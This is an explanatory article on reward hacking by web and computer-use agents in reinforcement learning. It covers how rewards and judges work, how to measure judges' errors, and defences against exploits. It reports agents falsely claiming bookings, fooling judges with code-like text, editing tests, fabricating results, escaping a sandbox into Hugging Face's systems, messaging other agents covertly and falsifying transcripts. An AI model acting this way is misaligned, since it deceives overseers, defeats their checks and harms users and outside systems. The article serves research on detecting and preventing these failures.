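# Reward hacking and reward model robustness in web and computer-use agents that take irreversible actions

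## How are web and computer-use agents trained, and what is reward hacking?

A web or computer-use agent is a language model that operates websites and desktop software on a person's behalf. It looks at the screen, clicks, types and calls tools, often for dozens of steps, until it reports that the task is finished. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate recorded demonstrations. Many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored well. On many tasks, the score comes from a second model that judges whether the attempt succeeded, and this judgment can be wrong. Reward hacking occurs when training leads the agent to get high scores without doing the work the scores are meant to measure. These agents also make payments, send messages and delete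 files, and some of these actions cannot be undone.

### One task, from search to payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room in Lisbon for the nights of 14 and 15 May, near the conference centre, for at most 300 euros in total, and to pay with the saved card. The cheapest suitable room has a non-refundable rate. The agent opens a booking site, enters the city and dates, sorts the results, opens a hotel's page, picks the rate, fills in the guest's name and presses the button that charges the card. It could go back and change any of these steps except the payment.

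*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for such work on live websites. At every step the agent receives an *observation*, which consists of a screenshot and text giving the page's address, the open tabs and what the previous action changed. It replies with written reasoning and one or more *actions* from a set of 13, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or going back. The "done" action ends the attempt and delivers the final answer to the user. The full sequence from the instruction to the end of the attempt is a *run*, or trajectory. A run also ends if the browser fails or the agent reaches its step limit, which in *OpenWebRL* is 15 early in training and 30 later. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing its next action. In practice it is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its context. Training changes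 the model's weights and so changes the policy.

The agent sees only part of the situation it is acting on. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, count application memory, files, network state and databases as parts of the environment's state that may never reach the screen. The formal model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a hidden state *s*, the agent receives an observation *o* that depends on that state, and the policy π chooses an action *a* from the history so far:

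π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

In the hotel task, the reservation is a row in the booking site's database, but the agent sees only a confirmation page. The two usually agree, but they may not if the form silently reset the dates or the bank declined the card just after the page loaded. The agent's view of its own run is also incomplete. Screenshots take up a lot of context, so Yang and colleagues keep only the latest one and rely on the agent's earlier reasoning as a written memory. A judge that scores the run from its screenshots can't see the underlying data either. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a saved file whose contents may decide whether the task succeeded but don't appear in any screenshot.

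### How a score changes the policy

An agent trained only to imitate demonstrations may click wrongly once and land on a page that no demonstration covered, where its next choice is even worse. Hu and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the accumulated error grows with the square of the run's length. Reinforcement learning lets the agent practise in the situations its own mistakes create. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a small model succeeded on an average of 39.3% of tasks across three live-web benchmarks. Imitating 412 successful runs by a larger model raised that to 52.0%, and reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks raised it to 68.4%.

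The training procedure has the current policy attempt one task several times. The runs differ because the policy is probabilistic. The procedure scores each run, then adjusts the weights so that the actions in the better-scored runs become more likely and those in the worse-scored runs less likely. It then repeats these steps with the next task.

A widely used version is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network (the critic) to estimate how well an attempt ought to go, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an expected one. GRPO drops the critic and compares each attempt with the others in its group. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a sample's value is then entirely relative to its peers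 from the same prompt. If run *i* receives reward rᵢ, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, the run's *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

For example, an agent might attempt the hotel task four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Run A books the right room. Run B books the right hotel for the wrong nights. Run C uses up its steps on the search page. Run D stops before paying but reports that it has booked the room. With correct scoring, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √0.1875, or about 0.433. Run A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If the judge instead believes run D's report and gives it a reward of 1, the mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5.

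| Run | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward if the judge believes run D | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right room, paid | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B: wrong nights, paid | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| C: ran out of steps | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D: false report, nothing paid | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |

One wrong verdict makes training encourage the false report just as strongly as the real booking, instead of discouraging it. It also weakens the training signal from run A. With or without this error, run B, which spent the user's money on the wrong nights, gets the same advantage as run C, which spent nothing.

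The algorithm applies a run's advantage to every token that the agent wrote in that run. A pointless detour in run A is therefore reinforced as much as the click that chose the right dates, and the useful actions stand out only over many runs. Yang and colleagues discard any group whose runs all receive the same reward, because it gives no basis for comparison. A clipping rule limits how far the policy moves by removing the incentive to push a token's probability too far in one update. Yang and colleagues set the limits at 1.28 times the old probability for a token in a good run and 0.8 times for one in a bad run. Standard GRPO also adds a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the one it started from, but they omit it to keep the training signal on the reward.

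### Where the reward comes from

The most direct source of reward is a program that checks the final state. In *Qwen-CUA*, the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab (2026) built about 40,000 tasks, each with an instruction, a reproducible starting state and a small program that inspects the result. Many of the tasks run on mock web services, which imitate familiar products and have an internal state that the trainers can set, read and reset. The agent gets only screenshots, while the checking program can read the underlying state and return a reward between 0 and 1. On a mock hotel site, for example, the program would look up the reservation and compare the guest, hotel, nights and payment with the instruction.

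These checks are precise, but only about what their designers thought to check, so Hu and colleagues treat them as task-specific approximations that an agent may still be able to game. They also take a lot of work to write. *SCALECUA* (2026) identifies the scarcity of verifiable tasks as a bottleneck and automates their production with more than 100 agents working in parallel. This produced over 24,000 verifiable tasks, and nearly 3,000 high-quality ones for reinforcement learning.

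The difficulty is more basic on the open web, because outsiders cannot query a real hotel site's reservations. Scale is also a problem. *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, contains 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, and writing and maintaining a state check for each task would be impractical. All three open-web pipelines in Yang and colleagues' comparison of training pipelines, including their own, therefore take their reward from judges. The pipelines that combine an interactive website with rule-based rewards use simulated or self-hosted sites.

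A judge is a language model that reads the instruction and the record of a run and gives a verdict. A *prompted judge* is a general model given instructions for the task. Yang and colleagues use GPT-4.1 this way, showing it the task, the agent's final answer, recent screenshots and the history of actions. One training run takes about 43,200 verdicts and costs about $545. A *trained reward model* is instead trained specifically to judge. The same team trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on 12,500 runs labelled by GPT-4.1, and the agent that learned from this cheaper judge did almost exactly as well on average (68.3% against 68.4%). Wang and colleagues train a judge that can send a second model into the live environment after the run, for instance to open the saved file. They then feed the judge's verdict to GRPO as a reward of 0 or 1. *DynaWeb* (2026) replaces much of the practice on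 real websites with practice on pages predicted by a learned model of the web. A model also assesses whether the agent completed the task, and this assessment supplies the reward of 0 or 1.

A judge's instructions can determine the reward. In an example from *WebGym*, an agent had to say which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. A judge with only the task description approved the answer, which listed the groups and gave some general reasons. A judge with a rubric, a list of required facts that a language model had written beforehand, checked the groups and the reasons separately. It rejected the run because the answer gave no reason specific to each group and the screenshots didn't support the reasons it did give. A human evaluator also rejected the run. *WebGym* also reports that rubrics are sometimes too strict, which wastes good runs.

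All these are *outcome rewards*, which give one score to a finished run. A *process reward* scores the individual steps. In the hotel task, an outcome judge gives run B zero, whereas a step judge could approve the search and the choice of hotel and mark down the step where the agent entered the wrong nights. GRPO can use either kind of reward. With step scores, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow it, so different parts of one run can receive different credit. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites one process reward model, GUI-Shepherd, that raised the success rate by 7.7 points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Some systems combine the two kinds. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, use one model to judge finished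 runs and two critics, one for the plan and one for the execution of single steps, to select training data.

### What counts as reward hacking

Whatever its source, the reward in training is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the user wants. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists the exploitation of such proxies as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. DeepMind (2020) retells a real case from the boat-racing game Coast Runners. An agent given extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

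Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have general causes and aren't just mistakes by individual designers. Several of these causes apply well to web agents. The reward can only imperfectly measure what happens in the outside world, such as whether a reservation exists after the thank-you page appears. A learned reward may assign far too high a value to unusual inputs. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may also stop tracking it once an agent optimises it hard, which economists call Goodhart's law.

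Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. Suppose a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1, but its proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 on the proxy, and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. That escape depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans to choose from. Over the set of all probabilistic policies, Skalse and colleagues proved, a pair of reward functions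 is unhackable only if the two rank every policy alike or one of them is constant and so ranks nothing.

By this standard, almost every judge of web agents is hackable. This means that a bad change in the agent's behaviour is possible, but not that training will produce it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the standard too strict to be useful. They start from a *base policy*, the behaviour the designers had in mind when they chose the reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. For the hotel agent, the natural base policy is the model after imitation learning. It seldom claims a booking it hasn't made, so a judge that accepts such claims is fairly accurate on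 its runs. Reinforcement learning can then produce an agent whose claims are less reliable.

Common usage is a little wider. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, include behaviour that bypasses the intended objective as well as behaviour that makes things worse. In this sense, an agent hacks its reward when the proxy reward rises but the intended reward does not, because the agent is earning the proxy reward by some means other than doing the task. An agent that has drifted into reporting bookings it never made is reward hacking whether or not it intends to deceive.

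Reward hacking is different from ordinary incompetence. Bu and colleagues study what they call policy-induced errors, such as clicking the wrong element, misreading the screen or pursuing the wrong subgoal. An agent that books the wrong nights and receives a reward of zero has made this kind of error, and the reward is correct.

Reward hacking requires judge errors that depend on something the agent can change, such as how confidently it words its final report. If the judge approves wrong bookings mainly when the report sounds certain, training favors certain-sounding reports. Random errors slow learning but don't steer it toward the wrong behavior. Suppose a judge approves 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones, with its mistakes falling entirely by chance. An agent whose true success rate is *p* then receives an average reward of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, so it can increase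 its reward only by succeeding more often.

A single failed task that the judge approved is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, and the training reward has to be compared with a separate measure of success. Yang and colleagues made that comparison when they replaced their usual judge with an off-the-shelf model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent's training reward rose higher than it did under better judges, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, was substantially lower. They call this reward hacking, which is correct in the wider sense of the term. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, they would also need to compare the agent's success rate with its rate before reinforcement learning began.

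## How do agents earn reward without doing the task?

An agent's reward depends on a signal that the task is finished, a judge or program that examines the run, and the computer environment in which the run and the check take place. Agents have learned to exploit all three. In the hotel task, an agent could end the attempt and report a booking it never made. It could word the report to mislead the judge. If it was practising on a mock booking site, it could get into the site's database and enter the reservation itself. Each exploit needs a different fix. Many of the best-measured cases come from agents that write code, but computer-use agents can often open the same files and run the same programs.

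### Declaring the task finished

An agent can avoid most of the work by stopping early. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to navigate a simulated app, whose screens form a tree linked by clickable icons. The agent should choose the action "complete" when it reaches the screen named in the instruction. The stated reward was 1 for reaching that screen and 0 otherwise, based on the simulator's own records rather than a model judge. Early in one training run, the average length of the agent's output fell sharply while its reward rose quickly. According to the researchers, the agent learned to choose "complete" too early and too often, instead of learning which icons to click, because the reward depended mainly on the last turn and every successful run ended with "complete". When they trained it with mostly click actions, its output length stayed steady and its reward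 rose gradually.

This explanation is incomplete, because stopping early should earn nothing if the agent is rewarded only for reaching the target screen. The project's separate reward for single-step training shows how a wrong "complete" action could still earn reward. It adds up marks for action type, click position, stated intent and format. A "complete" action automatically gets the position mark, and it gets the intent mark if the agent's explanation contains the words "target page". An agent that wrongly declares success loses the action-type mark but can still get the marks for position and intent. The researchers don't connect this rule with the exploit. They also plot only output length and reward for the exploiting agent, without the separate measure of success that would confirm reward hacking.

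Their fix would not suit a booking agent, because a booking agent must be able to stop. Its reward has to depend on whether the booking exists when the agent stops.

Programs that check the final state can also give reward without checking that the work was done. *CUA-Gym* (2026) uses language models to write computer-use tasks together with the code that rewards them. In early prototypes, some of this code gave 0.3 points if a spreadsheet existed at the right location, without opening it, so an agent could have earned the points with an empty file. Another piece of code marked a chart as verified without inspecting it, then gave 0.5 points for the verification. These faults arose when the model that wrote the reward code could see the scripts that set up the task. The developers now withhold those scripts, and an automatic scan sends code back for rewriting if it contains known patterns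 of superficial checking. These examples are faults in reward code rather than behaviour that an agent learned.

An agent did exploit a similar check in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026). The task was to build a machine-learning model in five steps and report how well it performed. The checking program required only three numbers in the report and a file with the model's name. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, made up plausible numbers, saved an empty file as the model, and passed. A second check caught this by recomputing the results on data the agent could not access.

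### Misleading the judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of an agent learning to confuse a model judge. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message or adding a calendar entry, with a reference list that human annotators wrote. Code checks values that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model judges free text, such as the wording of the reply, against the reference.

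Froger and colleagues used the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. On search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send the user the answer, so the reward depends heavily on the language model judge's assessment of that message. The agent learned to fill its message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code. In one task, the agent had to find the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. Its reply announced a result and continued with a long tangle of template commands but never gave a name, and the judge approved it. Froger and colleagues then added the same check on message style to every task, which stopped the exploit in later experiments. They don't report how often it had occurred.

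Froger and colleagues tested the repaired verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled, and 99% of the runs it approved were real successes. But those runs came from existing models attempting the benchmark, so they show little about how accurate the verifier would be on an agent trained for many steps with its approval as the reward. The code-like messages, for example, were probably rare before training rewarded them.

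An agent can also earn reward by using words that raise a model judge's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically revised the prompt of an agent that looked for software defects. A model judge scored the agent's written rationales and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The system rewrote the prompt so that the agent opened every rationale with a stock passage full of those keywords. The score went up, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The system changed only the prompt, not the model's weights, so this kind of exploit doesn't require reinforcement learning and can arise from any procedure that keeps whatever the judge scores highly.

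Judges that look at images can make mistakes even when they read no text from the agent. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot using only rewards that a vision-language model assigned from images. On a nut-fitting task, the model often signalled success before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. As a fix, the paper proposes using demonstrations to improve the judge's prompt. Judges of web agents also rely on vision-language models to decide from images whether a task is complete, though this experiment did not involve a website.

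A judge can be too lenient about how an agent works as well as about what it achieves. *Maco-RL* (2026) trained agents on a mixture of tasks and found that a permissive model grader penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one family of tasks. The team made the execution checks stricter, shortened the runs, and ended a run as soon as the agent made a malformed call, giving it zero reward. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. Agents can also exploit scores for single steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent may rerun the same test command several times to appear to be debugging, and uses fixed rules to penalise such repetition.

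Developers of web and phone agents have tried several ways to make judges harder to mislead. Hu and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, which queries the judge several times about a run's screenshots and accepts the run only if all the answers agree. This should remove many chance errors, but it would do less against a message that causes the same wrong answer every time. WebRL trains its reward model on the current agent's runs, so the training data includes the agent's new behaviour. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect screenshots that prove its success. This leaves the judge with less to read but gives the agent influence over what the judge sees. Hu and colleagues still regard judge reliability under sustained training as an open problem.

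### Finding the answer in the environment

Some agents find the solution somewhere the designers didn't mean them to look. Coding tasks often ask an agent to fix a bug that a real project's programmers have already fixed, so if the project's history is still on the machine, it may contain the solution. In an early training run, *Maco-RL* found that agents had recovered exposed solutions in 12.33% of all attempts on one set of tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more for training because the agent learns to repeat rewarded attempts. The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files from changes.

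*LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, lists how often such shortcuts appeared before its developers blocked them.

| What the agent did | Incidence before the defence | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works |
| Downloaded the reference solution | 1.9% | Block outside connections with a firewall |
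| Edited the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |

*LEGO-RL* separates these exploits from faults in which the reward does not depend on the agent's behaviour. In 2.5% of cases, the grading program itself applied the reference solution, so an agent that did nothing would have passed. A high score in those cases is not evidence that the agent had learned to cheat.

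A test case that is impossible to pass honestly can reveal an exploit that otherwise looks like excellent work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, runs that exploited the evaluation scored 100% on all six test suites, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The tests accidentally included one such impossible case, and the exploiting runs passed it.

For web agents, the nearest equivalent of a leaked solution is direct access to a mock website's internal state, such as its stored records. Checks of that state, like those in *Qwen-CUA*, are reliable only if the agent can't access it directly.

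### How often models take the shortcut

Thaman measured how often models cheat when an honest solution is available. The benchmark gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files. The tasks included processing data, analyzing system logs, speeding up programs and rebuilding damaged records. The instructions did not mention cheating or monitoring. Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately, because an agent can get the right answer by cheating. An automatic classifier searched each run's log for six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers, tampering with the evaluation and faking the output of a skipped step. A manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs found three false positives and no missed exploits.

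Shortcuts can be attractive because they take fewer steps than doing the task. In one log-analysis task, an honest solution took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 found a folder of grading data that the instructions didn't mention and copied the answer from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

Exploit rates on the standard tasks ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Thaman wrote harder versions that had more data, tighter limits and misleading material, but the same opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. Every model cheated more often on the harder versions, including the two that had not cheated on the standard ones.

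| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be statistically reliable on their own, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. Because these models are now old, the results are more useful as evidence about what encourages cheating than as estimates for current agents.

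The two DeepSeek models offer the closest comparison of training methods. They have the same architecture and the same initial training on text, but DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. The 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates are 0.1–2.6% for V3 and 10.0–18.5% for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero had the higher rate in every family of tasks. Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association, but not as proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because all of the later training differed. Reinforcement learning may have encouraged shortcuts, or the worked examples may have discouraged them. Reinforcement learning also does not always lead to a high exploit rate. The Claude 4.5 models did not have one, although by Thaman's account their training included reinforcement learning alongside training for safety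 and helpfulness.

Some tests linked up to seven tasks in a chain, with each task depending on the output of the one before. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The jump may be due more to the fifth task itself than to the length of the chain. In every family, the fifth task is the first one whose result the agent can't check, because the grader uses data the agent never sees. Web agents often can't check their results either, since a confirmation page may be their only evidence that a payment went through.

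Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the grading code, verifying each step and randomising intermediate outputs. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same in both conditions, so the changes removed opportunities to cheat but didn't necessarily make the models less inclined to cheat. During training, the same changes would also leave fewer successful exploits to reinforce.

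### Exploits on very long tasks

Long tasks give an agent more time to look for a weakness in the check. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tested 13 combinations of models and agent software on 20 programming projects, such as rewriting a large program in another language. Each combination attempted each project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, with time limits of two to ten hours. A language model read the full record of every run and scored it for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the checking program or opening a solution file. In 10.2% (132 runs), the agent submitted work with a deliberate attempt to bypass the check.

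None of the 132 earned a reward. Before accepting a project, Desai and colleagues had an adversarial agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they closed the gaps it found. They also hid the final tests, combined several kinds of check and, on some projects, restricted network access. On some projects, another agent used the finished product to see whether it worked. With these defences, even a determined attempt to cheat over several hours can fail to earn a reward.

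The figure of zero may be too low, because the audit could find only exploits that left traces in the record or set off one of the checks. Any other exploit would have earned a reward and counted as honest work. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rate of exploitation as a lower bound.

Rates also differed widely between models. Of the models with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. A failed exploit still leaves the user without usable work. In a separate analysis of 526 failed runs, Desai and colleagues classified 15.4% as reward hacking.

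### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, but they got around this restriction. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

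In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to exploits that had earned rewards in training. In one task, the agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could submit inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw in the set-up that gave it access to the original program, copied the program and received a positive reward.

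In another training task, which closely resembles the work of a web agent, the agent had to publish a post with a particular last-updated time on a practice social media site. The site's interface had no way to set that time. The agent explored the machine, gained administrator control and changed the time directly. This also earned a reward. The post ended up in the state the instruction demanded, so a program that checked only the final state would not have detected the fault, which was how the agent changed the time.

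OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task had increased over one training run that contributed to the research model. Cheating in general had also increased, and most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's history. OpenAI notes that cheating is hard to separate from acceptable shortcuts in training, because developers sometimes want agents to find unexpected shortcuts.

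Tasks that the agents could not solve played a large part. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%). During the incident, agents meant to work alone found a way to leave one another messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join in. Similar problems had appeared in training. In May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach, so it tried to get internet access.

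In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) agree that unsolvable tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The three researchers, from the AI risk organizations METR and Redwood Research, did their review on OpenAI's premises. They cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models reached the right answer to some impossible tasks another way.

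The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said they broke in to get the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes an attempt to find or steal answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Many had already decided their task was impossible, and they had found a general way to produce the secret strings without solving it. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any string they had not obtained through the intended weakness. They hoped to learn how to get past this check from records of other runs at Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

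This difference affects which fix would work. Protecting the answers better would stop an agent that is looking for them, but would do little about one that already has an answer and is trying to make it look legitimate. For that agent, removing impossible tasks or giving credit for correctly reporting that a task can't be done would help more. The incident also combines exploits that were separate in the earlier cases, since the agents broke into an outside system to mislead a judge.

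The accounts are also hard to reconcile on whether the run records were reliable. OpenAI reports that some agents tried to deceive the automatic grader by tampering with their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The two statements may refer to different logs. Either way, a judge that reads transcripts relies on a record that a capable agent may try to change.

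The review does not establish how training contributed to the behaviour, which was outside its agreed scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and could not run the research model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the large volume of material, although that model had taken part in the incident. They warn that its summaries may contain errors they did not catch. The evidence that training rewards encouraged the behaviour therefore comes only from OpenAI. It shows that exploits earned rewards and that probing increased, but it doesn't separate the effect of those rewards from the effects of impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents.

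OpenAI has since restricted network access in its research systems and extended its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It also plans to add reward models that penalise unsafe behaviour during training, and to set thresholds at which staff must intervene. In an OpenAI evaluation, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It created the evaluation and made this estimate after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

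## How accurate are the judges that score a finished run?

The best judges agree with human reviewers on about 90% of computer-use runs. But most judges approve failed runs more often than they reject successful ones, and they are much less accurate on failed runs whose records look like successes. Careful reviewers also disagree about which runs succeeded, so nobody can measure a judge's accuracy exactly.

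### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose an agent attempts the hotel task 100 times. A careful reviewer finds that it booked the right room in 40 runs and failed in the other 60. A judge then scores the same runs.

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Run failed | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The 12 failed runs that the judge approved are *false positives*, and the 8 successful runs that it rejected are *false negatives*. *Precision* is the share of approved runs that succeeded (32/44, or about 73%). *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the judge approved (32/40, or 80%), so the false negative rate is 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge approved (12/60, or 20%). *Accuracy*, or the agreement rate, is the share of all verdicts that match the reviewer's (80%).

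Accuracy can flatter a useless judge. One that rejected every run would be right 60% of the time here. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if the judge and the reviewer gave their verdicts independently:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The reviewer approves 40% of runs and the judge approves 44%, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.40 × 0.44 + 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.512. The observed agreement is 0.80, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512), or about 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that rejects every run would get 0.

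Precision and kappa also depend on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the same judge scores a weaker agent that succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs, and it approves 8 of the 10 successes and 18 of the 90 failures. Its accuracy is still 80% and its false positive rate is still 20%, but its precision falls to 31% (8/26) and its kappa to about 0.35. Agents in training often practise on tasks they usually fail, so a judge that looks adequate on a strong agent can mostly reward failures when it scores a weak one.

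### Why false positives do more damage in training

Random false positives and false negatives only slow learning. A ten-point rise in the false positive rate weakens the link between success and reward exactly as much as a ten-point fall in recall. The two kinds of error have different effects when they depend on what the agent does. If the judge rewards a particular way of failing, training makes that failure more common, whereas a false negative withholds an earned reward without giving the agent an easier way to get it.

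In group-relative training, wrongly approving a run can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose eight runs all fail and the judge approves one of them. That run gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so training encourages only the behaviour in a failed run. Now suppose one of the eight runs succeeds and the judge rejects it. All eight rewards are zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group and the computing time is wasted.

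*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) ranks judges by precision for this reason. The paper also considers a simpler training method, rejection fine-tuning, in which developers keep the runs that a judge approves and train the agent to imitate them. Every false positive then becomes a bad example to copy. The paper treats false negatives mainly as a loss of efficiency, because developers discard good runs.

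False negatives can do more harm if they follow a pattern. When a judge approves some successful runs in a group and rejects another, the rejected run gets a negative advantage, and training discourages a method that works. A judge that always rejected valid but unusual routes would train the agent to avoid them.

### AgentRewardBench, the starting point in 2025

Lù and colleagues built the first large test of judges for web agents. They collected 1,302 runs by agents based on four language models, across five existing benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the runs and recorded for each one whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have unintended side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions.

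None of the 12 judges tested reached 70% precision. The best was a version of GPT-4o that read a text outline of the final page. Its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it approved had failed, and its recall was 83.1%.

Many of the errors came from accepting the agent's claims as true. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had applied it. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge stated that the agent had bought it.

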